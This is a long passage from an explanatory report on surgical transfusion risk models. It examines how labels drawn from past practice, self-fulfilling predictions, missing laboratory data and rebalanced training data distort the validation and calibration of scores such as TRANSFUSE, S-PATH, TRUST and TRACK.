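*A simple clinical model for planning transfusion quantities in heart surgery* (Simeone, Franchi and colleagues, 2011) cites a survey in which about half of European heart surgery patients received red cells, with the share ranging from 8% to 90% between institutions. Sicker patients and harder operations explain some of that range, but probably not all of it. The paper also cites a study of seven Canadian hospitals in which patient and surgical factors could not account for the variation in large transfusions.

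A hospital unit in Siena transfused 67% of 3,315 patients, although its policy was normally to wait until haemoglobin fell below 7 g/dL unless the patient was bleeding or short of oxygen. Its team built a model that adds up units of blood for ten risk factors, such as four units for dialysis and one for a starting haematocrit of 40% or less. The team called patients "well transfused" if the amount of blood they received was within two units of the model's estimate, as it was for 78%. But the estimate is based on the team's own past practice. If the team had routinely given anaemic patients one unit too many, the model would have added a unit for anaemia, and those patients would have counted as well transfused.

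Differences between individual surgeons may matter less for prediction. When Lou and colleagues replaced each hospital's transfusion rate for a procedure with the surgeon's own rate, S-PATH did not improve meaningfully. Surgeons at the same hospital may have similar rates, or each may do too few operations of one type for their rate to be reliable. Anaesthetists also make many transfusion decisions during surgery.

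In the 45-hospital study, the median hospital checked haemoglobin or haematocrit in the 90 minutes before transfusion for only 56.8% of transfused patients, and a quarter of hospitals did so for less than 47%. Some of the unchecked transfusions were certainly right. A patient who bleeds fast loses red cells and plasma together, so the haemoglobin level falls late, and a good anaesthetist acts on the blood loss and blood pressure. However, about two in five transfused patients had no recent blood count that could be used afterwards to judge whether the transfusion was necessary.

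### What the threshold trials say about need

A patient needs a transfusion if they would do worse without it. Nobody can observe the same patient with and without a transfusion, but randomised trials can compare groups. In the main trials, clinicians transfuse one group when their haemoglobin falls to a restrictive threshold, usually 7 to 8 g/dL, and the other when it falls to a liberal threshold, usually 9 to 10 g/dL.

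The broadest summary is Cochrane's *Is it safe to use lower blood counts (haemoglobin levels)*, updated in October 2025 with 61 trials in 27,639 adults. Restrictive thresholds reduced the proportion of patients who received any red cells by 42%. The risk of death within 30 days was almost the same in both groups (risk ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.14), and rates of heart attack, stroke and infection did not differ clearly. Among patients bleeding from the stomach or intestines, deaths were 37% lower with a restrictive threshold. These averages combine very different policies. *Restrictive versus Liberal blood transfusion strategies for patients undergoing orthopedic surgery*, which covers 19 trials and 7,833 patients, shows how much policies can vary. Its "restrictive" thresholds ranged from 5.5 to 9.7 g/dL and its "liberal" ones from 7 to 10, so one trial's restrictive threshold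 could be higher than another's liberal one.

TRICS-III is the largest transfusion trial in heart surgery. *Current perspectives and updates on transfusion strategies in critically ill anemic patients* summarises it along with trials in brain injury. *Liberal or Restrictive Postoperative Transfusion in Patients at High Cardiac Risk* (2025) reports the TOP trial, in which 16 US veterans' hospitals enrolled patients who had become anaemic after major vascular or general surgery.

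| Trial | Thresholds (g/dL) | Outcome | Restrictive | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRICS-III, 5,243 heart surgery patients | 7.5 v 8.5–9.5 | Death, heart attack, stroke or new kidney failure | 11.4% | 12.5% |
| TOP, 1,428 patients at high cardiac risk | 7 v 10 | Death, heart attack, coronary procedure, kidney failure or stroke within 90 days | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| TOP, same patients | 7 v 10 | Irregular heartbeat, heart failure or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 9.9% | 5.9% |
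| Taccone and colleagues, 820 patients with acute brain injury | 7 v 9 | Poor neurological outcome within 180 days | 72.6% | 62.6% |

TRICS-III supports giving less blood in heart surgery by using a restrictive transfusion threshold. The confidence interval for the difference in outcomes ran from 2.9 percentage points in favour of the restrictive threshold to 0.7 points against it, and a substudy of 4,531 patients found almost identical rates of kidney injury in the two groups.

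TOP is harder to interpret because its main outcome did not differ significantly, but the confidence interval was wide enough to include a 35% reduction with liberal transfusion or a 24% increase. The four-point difference in other heart complications may be a chance finding, since it was one of five secondary results and its 99% confidence interval barely excluded no effect. It is still a reason not to treat 7 g/dL as safe for every patient with heart disease. Nearly all the patients were men, and 91% had vascular surgery.

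Brain injury is the clearest exception. When Cochrane pooled four trials with 2,297 critically ill patients, poor neurological outcomes were 14% more common with restrictive thresholds. A recent heart attack is probably another exception. *Current advances in 2025* (Saifee, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes three sets of guidelines that now suggest liberal transfusion for these patients. One set estimates that a restrictive threshold raises mortality by 1.2 percentage points, with an interval from a 0.6-point reduction to a 2.6-point increase. The guidelines rate the certainty of the evidence as low, which seems fair.

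*Recommendations for implementing patient blood management*, by a Hong Kong expert panel, bases its transfusion thresholds on evidence of this kind. It recommends transfusing most surgical patients at a haemoglobin level of 7 to 8 g/dL and those with stable heart disease at 8 g/dL. For patients with acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or threatened heart attack) or anaemic heart failure, it recommends considering transfusion at 9 to 10 g/dL. By these thresholds, most of the 150 extra transfusions at hospital B were unnecessary, although a few of those patients may have had a heart condition that justified transfusion.

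The rules work less well during rapid bleeding, where the Cochrane team also asks for more research. In practice, need can therefore be defined as either a haemoglobin level below the threshold for the patient's condition or bleeding fast enough to bring it below that threshold before blood could arrive. Two ongoing trials may change the thresholds. The LIBERAL trial is comparing 7.5 and 9 g/dL in surgical patients aged 70 or over, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Liberal Transfusion Strategy in Elderly Patients (LIBERAL)* lists it as closed to recruitment but still active. ANZCA's *TRICS IV trial* describes another trial of transfusion thresholds, which is still recruiting heart surgery patients aged 65 or under.

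### Predictions that change the outcome

When clinicians act on a model's predictions, they affect the outcomes that the hospital later uses to judge the model. Their actions can make a bad prediction come true or a good one appear wrong.

Suppose a model predicts a transfusion risk of 20% for each of 1,000 patients, but clinicians would normally transfuse only 100 of them. Because of the prediction, the hospital crossmatches two units of blood for each patient and puts them in the operating theatre's refrigerator. Clinicians still transfuse the 100 patients who would have received blood anyway. Another 100 have a haemoglobin of about 8.5 g/dL, and their anaesthetists, who would otherwise have waited, give a unit because it is there. The hospital has now transfused 200 of the 1,000 patients, as the model predicted, although they bled no more than they would have without the prediction. This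 example assumes that clinicians give blood more readily when it is nearby, which a later section examines.

Now suppose the 20% prediction was right, and clinicians respond by giving the flagged patients tranexamic acid, a drug that slows the breakdown of clots. HealthDay's *Tranexamic acid yields lower incidence of red cell transfusion in noncardiac surgery* (2026) reports a trial in which ten Canadian hospitals switched at random between the drug and a placebo every four weeks. Among 8,273 patients at high risk of transfusion, 7.4% received red cells with the drug and 9.8% without it, a 27% relative reduction, and 2.1% of patients in each group developed blood clots in their veins. If the drug works equally well for the flagged patients, 146 of them need blood instead of 200, so the model appears to overestimate risk even though it helped prevent 54 transfusions.

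| Response to the flag | Predicted risk | Transfused before use | Transfused after use | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood placed in theatre | 20% | 10% | 20% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Tranexamic acid | 20% | 20% | 14.6% | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The AUROCs cover all 2,000 patients and assume that 20 of the unflagged patients receive blood in every scenario. Both usual performance measures improve in the hospital that gave unnecessary blood and worsen in the one that avoided transfusions.

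Updating the model can make the problem worse. In the first hospital, retraining would perpetuate the 20%. If all the flagged patients had the same operation, that operation's past transfusion rate would also double, raising S-PATH's predictions for later patients. In the second hospital, recalibration would lower the predicted risk to 14.6%. If the hospital gave tranexamic acid only above a predicted risk of 15%, such patients would no longer receive it and transfusions would return to 200.

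*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) provides the general theory. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after clinicians start using it, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse than before. They prove that a model can be both. In their simulations with plausible treatment effects, the AUROC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1.

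They also prove that if a model was calibrated before use and is still calibrated afterwards, it either changed no one's treatment or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment had no effect. Perfect calibration after launch is therefore a poor goal for a model that should change what clinicians do. However, worse calibration does not prove success, because the model may fit the hospital's patients badly.

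A rising AUROC can be a good or bad sign, depending on what the hospital did before it used the model. In the first example, the hospital had not been setting blood aside for these patients, and the AUROC rose because flagged patients received more blood than they needed. If the hospital had previously crossmatched blood for everyone and used the model to stop doing so for low-risk patients, the AUROC could rise because those patients no longer received unnecessary units. The proofs cover only simple cases, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and an earlier policy of treating everybody or nobody. Real hospitals are more complicated, but these simple conditions are enough to produce the problems in the examples above.

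### The operation that never happens

Suppose a model overestimates a patient's risk of dying after emergency bowel surgery, the surgeon decides not to operate, and the patient dies of the bowel disease. The death appears to confirm the prediction, even if surgery would have saved the patient.

*Operative and non-operative management for intestinal emergencies* describes a Scottish hospital where surgeons declined to operate on 100 of 314 emergency patients, citing poor fitness in 74% of those cases. Within 30 days, 63% of the patients who did not have surgery had died, compared with 13% of those who did. A risk-adjusted analysis estimated that 30–40% of the patients who were declined would have died even with surgery. That would mean 23 to 33 avoidable deaths among the 100 patients, but the true number could be much smaller, because surgeons at the bedside see frailty that is not captured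 by the risk adjustment and some patients refuse surgery.

Decisions against surgery usually rest on more than a risk score. *Risk scores' performance and their impact on operative decision-making in left-sided endocarditis* describes 46 patients with infected heart valves who did not have the surgery that guidelines recommended. Their average predicted risk of death was 9.4%, compared with 23.3% for patients who had surgery. The stated reasons for not operating included bleeding in the brain and advanced cancer, but never a high score. Still, risk estimates can influence a surgeon's judgement. In *Surgical decision making in the setting of severe traumatic brain injury*, neurosurgeons who saw published risk estimates for a hypothetical patient put the chance of 30-day survival at a median of 40%, compared with 58% among those who did not see them.

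When a low survival prediction leads doctors to withhold treatment, retraining the model on the resulting deaths can lower the prediction further. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only when the chance is at least 10%, so these patients go without it and die. When developers retrain the model on those deaths, the predicted chance of survival falls to 0%.

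Most surgical risk models have a different gap in their data, because surgical registries contain only patients who had an operation. The registries have no outcomes for patients whom surgeons turn down, so they can't show whether a model was wrong about them. Britain has begun to fill this gap for emergency bowel surgery. The National Emergency Laparotomy Audit (2026) published its first report on patients who did not have the operation, and the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *First National NoLap Report launched today* (2026) gives the total as 943 patients at 91 hospitals. According to HQIP, the partnership that commissions the audit, the notes for 27.7% of these patients contained no formal risk assessment, so they don't show what risk the surgeon had in mind.

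### Better labels and better questions

The most direct remedy is to train a transfusion model on a label closer to need, such as a low haemoglobin level or heavy blood loss. But a transfusion raises the haemoglobin level, so a patient who receives blood at 9 g/dL may never fall to 7.5 g/dL, and it is impossible to tell from the record whether she would have fallen that low without the transfusion.

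Researchers can estimate the missing value with the allowable-loss formula from the first section. The 50 kg woman in the earlier example has 3.25 litres of blood and a starting haematocrit of 30%. If she loses 0.8 litres and receives a unit, her haematocrit without the unit would have been about 30 × (1 − 0.8/3.25), or 22.6%. That is above the 21% limit, so the label would be "not needed". If she actually lost 1.1 litres, her haematocrit would have been 19.8% and the label would be "needed". Estimates of blood loss during surgery can easily be wrong by 0.3 litres. Clinicians also measure haemoglobin more often when they are worried, so restricting the data to patients with a recent measurement would skew the sample.

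Expert review can account for circumstances that a formula misses. The Siena team examined the 741 patients whose transfusions differed from the model's estimate by more than two units. Of the 438 whom the model classed as over-transfused, 82% had suffered an unpredictable event such as bleeding or heart failure, so many of them probably did need the extra blood. This weakens the team's suggestion that unnecessary transfusion might explain why 71% of the over-transfused group had complications, compared with 31.5% of "well transfused" patients. But the team did not review the 2,574 patients who matched the model, and routine unnecessary transfusions would be in that group.

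A hospital would do better to review a random sample of all its transfusions against agreed thresholds, without showing reviewers the model's predictions. If 30% of 300 transfusions proved unnecessary, the 95% confidence interval would be about 25% to 35%. That is precise enough to estimate how much the hospital's habits inflate its transfusion rate, but 300 cases are far too few to train a new model. Reviewers from the same hospital may share its habits.

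The most ambitious models predict what would happen to a patient under each possible treatment, an approach called prediction under intervention. Saifee and colleagues describe one for premature babies with very few platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. It estimates the risk of major bleeding or death within three days if the baby receives platelets within six hours, and the risk if doctors withhold them for three days. Its developers built it with data on 1,042 babies and tested it on another 637. The benefit of transfusion was clearest when the platelet count was below 20 × 10⁹ per litre.

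For red cells, ordinary hospital records are an unreliable source for this kind of model because doctors give more blood to sicker patients. *Impact of red blood cell transfusion on clinical outcomes after cardiovascular surgery* acknowledges this problem in its own comparison of transfused and untransfused patients, and notes that randomised trials have generally found no significant difference in deaths between transfusion thresholds. A model that learned from the raw comparison would advise against blood for patients who need it. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend training on trial data where possible, since statistical adjustment works only if the records include every important reason for the treatment. The threshold trials could provide such data for red cells, but they compared transfusion policies, so they are more useful for deciding when to transfuse than for estimating the effect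 of a single unit.

A simpler partial remedy for hospitals that use S-PATH is to adopt restrictive thresholds first, then calculate the transfusion rates they supply to the model only from operations performed after the change. The rest of the model would still reflect the habits of the hospitals that supplied its training data, and a procedure's rate would not be reliable until the hospital had performed it 50 times under the new policy.

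## Moving a model to another hospital and to live records

A hospital that adopts a model built elsewhere has different patients and transfusion habits, and its staff may record the same facts differently. Running the model on live records also changes the data it receives, because a prediction made before surgery can use only what is in the record at that moment. Models often rank patients almost as well after such a move, but their thresholds and predicted risks may no longer be right.

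### The TRANSFUSE score in the Bronx and Boston

The clearest example among transfusion models is TRANSFUSE, the hand-calculated score in *Development and Validation of a Risk Model to Predict Intraoperative Blood Transfusion*. Its developers used 205,200 operations at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx to select 24 facts about the patient and the operation, each worth 1 to 16 points, with severe anaemia worth the most. They classed patients with 30 or more of the 62 possible points as high risk. They chose this cut-off with the Youden index, which maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged). When 2% of patients need blood, this method gives one missed case the same weight as 49 false alarms.

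The developers then applied the same cut-off to later patients at Montefiore and to patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, 816,618 patients in all.

| | Bronx, 2016–2021 (development) | Bronx, 2021–2023 | Boston, 2008–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 205,200 | 68,454 | 542,964 |
| Received red cells during surgery | 4,031 (2.0%) | 1,468 (2.1%) | 13,163 (2.4%) |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
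| Sensitivity | 86.8% | 89.6% | 60.0% |
| Specificity | 82.3% | 78.7% | 92.5% |
| Transfused patients classed as low risk | 532 | about 153 | about 5,265 |

In Boston, the score missed 5,265 of the patients who went on to receive blood, or two in five, although its AUROC hardly fell. If sensitivity had stayed at 86.8%, it would have missed about 1,740. The developers wrote that no recalibration was required.

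The published figures also suggest that the score's probabilities were too low in Boston. In the development data from the Bronx, 8.9% of high-risk patients and 0.3% of low-risk patients received blood, compared with 16.5% and 1.1% in Boston. At the Bronx rates, Boston would have had about 5,800 transfused patients, less than half the actual number. This check is rough because it reduces a 62-point scale to two groups, but the gap is hard to explain if the score needed no recalibration. Predicting a 2% risk for every patient would give about the same Brier score as the model's 0.02 in the development data.

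### Laboratory results that went missing

A likely reason for the fall in sensitivity is visible in the article's description of the patients. The Bronx columns below combine both periods.

| Recorded before surgery | Bronx, no transfusion | Boston, no transfusion | Bronx, transfused | Boston, transfused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild anaemia | 28.1% | 17.9% | 28.2% | 53.0% |
| Moderate anaemia | 13.6% | 0.2% | 45.3% | 0.8% |
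| Severe anaemia | 2.1% | under 0.1% | 16.2% | 0.3% |
| Low albumin | 8.0% | 0.1% | 26.4% | 0.6% |
| Low platelets | 5.7% | 0.1% | 16.1% | 0.5% |
| Abnormal INR (slow clotting) | 6.4% | 0.1% | 23.2% | 0.5% |

These can hardly be real differences between patients. Of the 13,163 surgical patients transfused at a large referral hospital, more than 143 must have had moderate or severe anaemia. The article does not explain the gap, but most numerical laboratory results probably never reached the Boston dataset, or reached it in a form that the score could not use. Among patients who did not receive blood, the Boston rates of moderate anaemia, low albumin, low platelets and abnormal INR are all roughly a fortieth to a seventieth of the Bronx rates, as would be expected if only about 2% of patients had usable results. Mild anaemia is much more common in the Boston data, perhaps because it came from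 a diagnosis code that does not give the severity.

The developers filled in missing values with estimates, a step called imputation. If the estimates are close to normal, a patient with a missing result looks healthy. Someone with 38 points, 16 of them for severe anaemia, drops to 22 when the blood count is missing and falls below the cut-off of 30. When many patients lose points, their ranking changes little, which would explain the steady AUROC, but far fewer reach the cut-off. The score flagged 19.1% of patients in the development data and about 9% in Boston.

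The same fault may have distorted the developers' finding that 35.4% of transfused patients had no anaemia before surgery. The share is 10% in the Bronx and 46% in Boston when calculated separately.

If missing results are the cause, recalibration in Boston would correct the average predicted risk but would not help distinguish anaemic patients from healthy ones. The hospital would have to find the laboratory data. It could detect the problem before using the score by comparing how often each risk factor appears in its own records and in the development data, which requires no outcome data. A clinician calculating the score by hand would notice that a blood count was missing, so TRANSFUSE may work better at the bedside in Boston than these results imply. Montefiore, however, is building the score into its electronic record.

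### One cut-off for every operation

Even at its home hospital, the same cut-off corresponds to different transfusion risks in different operations. In liver transplants at Montefiore, the surgical team already uses the TRANSFUSE score to decide how many units to crossmatch. Of the 215 liver transplant patients in the study, 65.1% received red cells. Among those classed as low risk, 48.9% received blood, and 38% received three units or more. The low-risk group was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 48.9% is wide (34% to 64%), but even its lower end is about a third of patients.

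Among patients labelled low-risk, 30% of those having aortic aneurysm repair received blood, compared with about 4% of those having bowel resection. The developers chose the 30-point cut-off for all surgical patients, most of whom have operations that rarely involve transfusion. In an operation where two-thirds of patients need blood, the low-risk and high-risk labels barely distinguish those who need it from those who don't. The Montefiore team more sensibly uses the score itself instead of the label, but a hospital that copied only the cut-off could leave transplant patients without crossmatched blood.

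The developers also trained three machine-learning models on the same data. In their results, they describe TRANSFUSE's accuracy as comparable to that of these models, but in their conclusion they say it performed better. The more modest description is safer. Staff can calculate a simple score like this anywhere, although some of its inputs may be hard to obtain. For example, TRANSFUSE measures surgical complexity with work relative value units, which US insurers use to pay doctors. A hospital in a country without them would need a substitute.

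### What the live record contains

A live system has to obtain every input before the operation. Wingert, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe how this was done at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality*. Their random forest originally predicted death in hospital from 58 inputs, but the version they ran live from May 2021 to December 2023 used 32.

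Each input needed its own feed into a database with limited capacity, so the team removed 24 timestamps that had little effect on the predictions. They had to drop the procedure code because it was not available until after surgery. They also dropped the patient's preoperative location because the record sometimes listed it as "perioperative" for people who had come from a ward or intensive care.

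A transfusion model such as S-PATH relies on knowing the procedure, because it starts from the hospital's past transfusion rate for that operation. But a surgeon may book the operation in free text, which a clerk or a program must match to a code. Text that mentions the oesophagus could refer to an endoscopy, which almost never involves a transfusion, or to removal of the oesophagus, which involves one in perhaps 10% of cases. A wrong match gives S-PATH the wrong starting rate, even if the patient's other data are good. Hospitals can measure the error by comparing the codes assigned before surgery with the final billing codes for the same operations.

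Codes from different hospitals may not correspond. *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combined data from hospitals in Seoul and Chengdu by sorting all operations into nine broad groups. The "other" group held 11.8% of the operations in Seoul and 1.3% of those in Chengdu. It contained different kinds of surgery at each hospital, so a model trained on this category in Seoul would misapply it in Chengdu.

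A hospital's transfusion rate for a rare procedure is uncertain even when every operation is coded correctly. If a hospital has done an operation 10 times without a transfusion, the true rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper 95% limit). After 50 such operations, the minimum that S-PATH's developers recommend, the limit is still 6%, which is above the 5% threshold in many blood ordering schedules. A hospital can get a steadier rate by pooling similar procedures, as Frank and colleagues did for their schedule, but the pooled rate may be too low for the riskiest procedure in the group.

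Differences in units can cause larger errors. US laboratories report haematocrit as a percentage, such as 36, while many others report it as a fraction, such as 0.36. If a decision tree asks whether the haematocrit is below 30, it will classify every patient whose result is a fraction as severely anaemic, and the predicted risks will be too high for the whole hospital. A range check can catch this, but unless the results are first converted to common units, it will discard every haematocrit in the hospital and leave the model with the kind of missing data that probably affected TRANSFUSE in Boston. Huang and colleagues converted laboratory results to common units before treating implausible values as missing.

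Some results are missing because nobody has done the test yet. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Identify Patients* describes a model that the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's hospital network built with data on 1,477,561 patients and now uses before surgery. It recommends making predictions several weeks ahead if possible, to leave time to improve the patient's health, but a prediction made that early may have to use an old blood count or none. At UCLA, the data were transferred an average of 16.4 hours before surgery, and a prediction made then may come too late to treat anaemia or resolve a difficult antibody screen.

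The planned operation can also change. Of the 3,858 cases for which the UCLA system sent a prediction to the record, only 60.8% went on to surgery. A surgeon may add a procedure or change a keyhole operation to an open one. TRANSFUSE gives points to operations that start outside normal working hours, so if a planned operation is delayed until the evening, the patient's score rises although nothing about the patient has changed. The UCLA program recalculated the risk as new data arrived and sent an average of 2.2 results per case. A hospital that calculates the risk only once, at booking, would miss these changes.

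### Heart surgery scores in other countries

A transfusion score can perform worse in a different group of patients even when the records are sound, as two older scores for heart surgery show. TRUST (Transfusion Risk Understanding Scoring Tool), from Toronto, gives one point for each of eight factors, including haemoglobin below 13.5 g/dL, weight below 77 kg and age over 65. TRACK (Transfusion Risk and Clinical Knowledge), from Italy, gives seven points for complex surgery, six for older age, four for female sex, two for low weight and one for each percentage point of haematocrit below 40%.

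*Validation of Blood Transfusion Risk Scores (TRACK and TRUST)* (Cunha, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) tested both scores on 498 patients in Recife, Brazil, 58% of whom received red cells. The AUROC was 0.615 for TRUST and 0.678 for TRACK. Earlier studies of TRACK had found AUROCs of 0.71 in Italy and Britain, 0.756 in India and 0.768 in the United States.

Cunha and colleagues suggest that differences in nutrition and transfusion protocols lowered the scores' accuracy. Average haemoglobin before surgery was 11.3 g/dL in Recife and 13.4 in Toronto. If the values follow a bell curve, about half of the Toronto patients were below TRUST's limit of 13.5, compared with 84% in Recife, so this factor hardly distinguished the Recife patients from one another. TRACK counts each percentage point of haematocrit, so it can still separate mild from severe anaemia, which may be why it did better. Its best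 cut-off fell from 22 points in the American study to 12 in Recife, and even that cut-off identified only 61% of transfused patients.

The Brazilian team reports that TRACK was well calibrated and TRUST was not, but their test could not show whether either score's original probabilities were right. They fitted a new logistic regression to their own patients, with the score as its only input, and compared that model's predictions with the same patients' outcomes. Even if the original TRACK had predicted half of everyone's true risk, the new regression would have corrected the error before the test.

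*Comparison of scoring systems for bleeding in open cardiac surgery patients* (Yakın, Düzyol and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse ranking in Turkey. It compared seven scores in 400 people having non-emergency coronary bypass operations, and TRUST predicted transfusion best. Everyone had the same type of operation, so TRACK's seven points for complex surgery could not help to separate them, which may explain some of the difference from Brazil. The Turkish hospital also had its own transfusion rules, under which it generally avoided giving blood at a haemoglobin level of 8 g/dL or above.

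Neither score is better everywhere, and a hospital can't tell from a study in another country which will suit its patients. The TRANSFUSE developers' comparison is even less helpful, because they applied TRUST, a score designed for heart surgery, to all kinds of surgery. Its AUROC in the Bronx was only 0.64. Local testing is hard to avoid for newer models too. S-PATH's advantage over the MSBOS approach varied between hospitals for reasons that Lou and colleagues could not identify, and most of the community hospitals in their study were in Michigan.

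### Mortality and complication models after a move

Models that predict death and complications show the same difference between ranking and calibration. Huang and colleagues trained one version of a neural network at Seoul National University Hospital and another at West China Hospital in Chengdu, then tested each at both hospitals. The network uses heart rate, blood pressure and other measurements from the operation. It can't guide blood orders because it gives its prediction as surgery ends, but the study reports calibration more fully than most.

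| Training hospital | Test hospital | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Seoul | 0.937 | 0.35 | −4.06 |
| Seoul | Chengdu | 0.878 | 0.28 | −4.63 |
| Chengdu | Chengdu | 0.907 | 0.40 | −4.11 |
| Chengdu | Seoul | 0.908 | 0.49 | −3.85 |

The network's AUROCs were good in both countries, but they didn't reveal large errors in its predicted risks. By the calibration formula given earlier, Seoul patients given a predicted risk of 50% by their own hospital's version had an actual risk of about 1.7%. When that version was used in Chengdu, the figure was about 1%. Most of the error existed before the move, so a hospital can't assume that a model's probabilities were right even where its developers built it. The slopes are imprecise because there were only 53 deaths in the Chengdu test data and 128 in Seoul's, but the error is far too large to be due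 to chance.

The thresholds were just as specific to each hospital. The Seoul version identified about 81% of deaths in Seoul at a threshold of 0.34, while the Chengdu version identified about the same share in Chengdu at 0.025. Huang and colleagues recommend recalibrating the network and choosing a threshold at each new hospital.

The errors can be much smaller. Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, studied 35,702 patients at three Japanese hospitals that belong to one medical school. They trained their models at two hospitals and tested them at the third, using each hospital as the test site in turn. The outcome was death in hospital or any of four serious complications within 30 days, and 10.9% of patients had it.

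For the models that used data from before, during and just after surgery, the AUROC was 0.810 to 0.817 when the researchers combined the three tests. Predicted risks were somewhat too high overall. In the model with the largest error, patients with a predicted risk of 30% had an actual risk of about 24%. The direction of the error depended on the hospital. At the smallest of the three hospitals, logistic regression underestimated high risks, so patients with a predicted risk of 30% had an actual risk of about 39%, while the two gradient boosting models were close to correct.

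Nishino and colleagues also trained the models on patients from all three hospitals up to 2023 and tested them on later patients there. Calibration was almost perfect, with slopes between 1.00 and 1.05. Moving these models to a sister hospital therefore worsened calibration more than the passage of about a year did. Differences in treatment habits may be one reason. Most of the complications were infections, which the researchers identified by at least 72 hours of antibiotics after surgery. If doctors at one hospital prescribe longer courses, it will appear to have more infections, just as a hospital that transfuses readily appears to have patients who need more blood.

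At UCLA, the live version of the mortality model had an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.925 for the original. Wingert and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the missing inputs and the change in patients. The original test had included outpatients, who very rarely die and are easy to rank below sick inpatients, but the live system covered only inpatients at the larger of two hospitals. The team changed the inputs and the patients together, so their effects can't be separated.

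Wingert and colleagues make clear that the live model's output, which runs from 0 to 1, is not a probability. They put patients who scored above 0.5 on a high-risk list, partly because that gave clinicians a manageable number to review each day. At the slightly lower cut-off of 0.43, only 5.8% of flagged patients died. The model's Brier score was 0.124. Predicting the average death rate of 1.8% for everyone would have scored better, at less than 0.02.

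The article nevertheless describes the model as better calibrated than the ASA physical status, a rating of general health that anaesthetists assign before surgery. It gives the rating a Brier score of 8.54, but the score cannot exceed 1 when the predictions are probabilities. The researchers evidently put the ASA classes, which are whole numbers from 1 upwards, into a formula meant for probabilities. Their comparison of AUROCs, 0.870 for the model and 0.814 for the ASA rating, is sound because AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked.

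Results from small external tests are much less certain. *Predicting the Unpredictable* reports that the calculator for gynaecological cancer surgery had an AUROC of 0.752 for death in 416 new patients, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.570 to 0.935. At a specificity of 90%, the full version identified 57.1% of deaths and a shorter version identified 42.9%. Those percentages match four and three deaths out of seven, so the versions probably differed by one patient. For complications, which were far more common, the AUROC was 0.698, with a much narrower interval of 0.641 to 0.755.

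### Differences between groups of patients

A model can perform well on average but badly for some groups of patients. Lou and colleagues checked S-PATH by race and found no meaningful difference in performance, but most developers do not report such a check. *Recommendations for Equitably Evaluating Clinical Decision Support*, from the University of Minnesota Medical School, summarises a review of 84 evaluations of surgical decision support, of which only 5 (6%) included an equity analysis. The reviewers propose adding equity to RE-AIM, an existing framework for evaluating such systems.

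TRANSFUSE's developers argue that the large difference in racial and ethnic mix between their two hospitals supports using the score in diverse populations. In the Bronx, 29% of patients were Black, 39% Hispanic and 14% White, compared with 10%, 5% and 69% in Boston. This evidence is weak because the hospital and its records changed along with the patients, and sensitivity fell by 27 percentage points. A hospital would need the sensitivity for each group to know whether the score misses patients in some groups more often than in others.

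Missing data could cause such a difference. People who see doctors less often have fewer blood results on file, and if a program fills the gaps with normal values, it will underestimate their risk. Their doctors may then have no blood ready, even though the model would have predicted well with the missing results.

A model's choice of inputs can also favour one group. TRANSFUSE uses sex only to set the threshold for anaemia (haemoglobin below 12 g/dL in women and below 13 g/dL in men), and it does not use weight. At 12.5 g/dL, a 90 kg man gets points for mild anaemia and a 50 kg woman gets none, although he can lose about twice as much blood before he needs a transfusion (about 2.8 litres compared with 1.4, by the allowable-loss formula in the first section with a lowest acceptable haematocrit of 21%). Results by sex would show whether the score misses more women in practice, which depends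 on the operations they have and how much they bleed.

Few hospitals have enough transfused patients to make these checks alone. The median hospital in the S-PATH study had roughly 950 transfused patients over two years, so a group making up 5% of them would have about 48. If a model flagged 43 of the 48, its sensitivity for that group would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 95%. Pooling data from several hospitals would narrow the interval, but it could hide a recording fault that affects the group at only one hospital.

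## Why predicted risks run too high, and how they are corrected

A surgical risk model can overestimate nearly every patient's risk, even at the hospital that built it. One common cause is training on a sample in which far more patients have the outcome than in ordinary practice. Another is that surgeons and anaesthetists now use less blood than they did when the training data were collected. A hospital can often correct the predictions with a short formula, but the right formula depends on the cause and on how many transfusions the hospital has on record.

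### Rebalanced training data

If 2% of patients need blood, a program that predicts "no transfusion" for everyone is right 98% of the time but identifies none of the patients who need it. A well-calibrated model can look almost as useless if its developers flag only patients with a predicted risk above 50%, because few patients reach that level. Many developers therefore rebalance the training data until about half the patients in it have the outcome.

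Random undersampling discards patients without the outcome, while random oversampling duplicates patients with it. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial patients whose characteristics fall between those of two similar transfused patients. From a 70-year-old with a haematocrit of 24% and a 60-year-old with a haematocrit of 30%, it might create a 65-year-old with a haematocrit of 27%. Class weighting keeps the original patients but makes errors on transfused patients count more during training, 49 times as much if 2% of patients receive blood.

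The effect on predicted risks follows from Bayes' rule. For a patient with characteristics *x*, if a share π of the training patients received blood:

odds of transfusion = [P(*x* | transfused) ÷ P(*x* | not transfused)] × [π ÷ (1 − π)]

Discarding untransfused patients at random does not change how common each set of characteristics is within either group, so the first bracket stays the same. The second bracket rises from 2/98 to 1. A model trained on the half-and-half sample therefore learns odds that are 49 times too high.

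| True risk | Risk reported after half-and-half training |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 20% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 10% | 84% |

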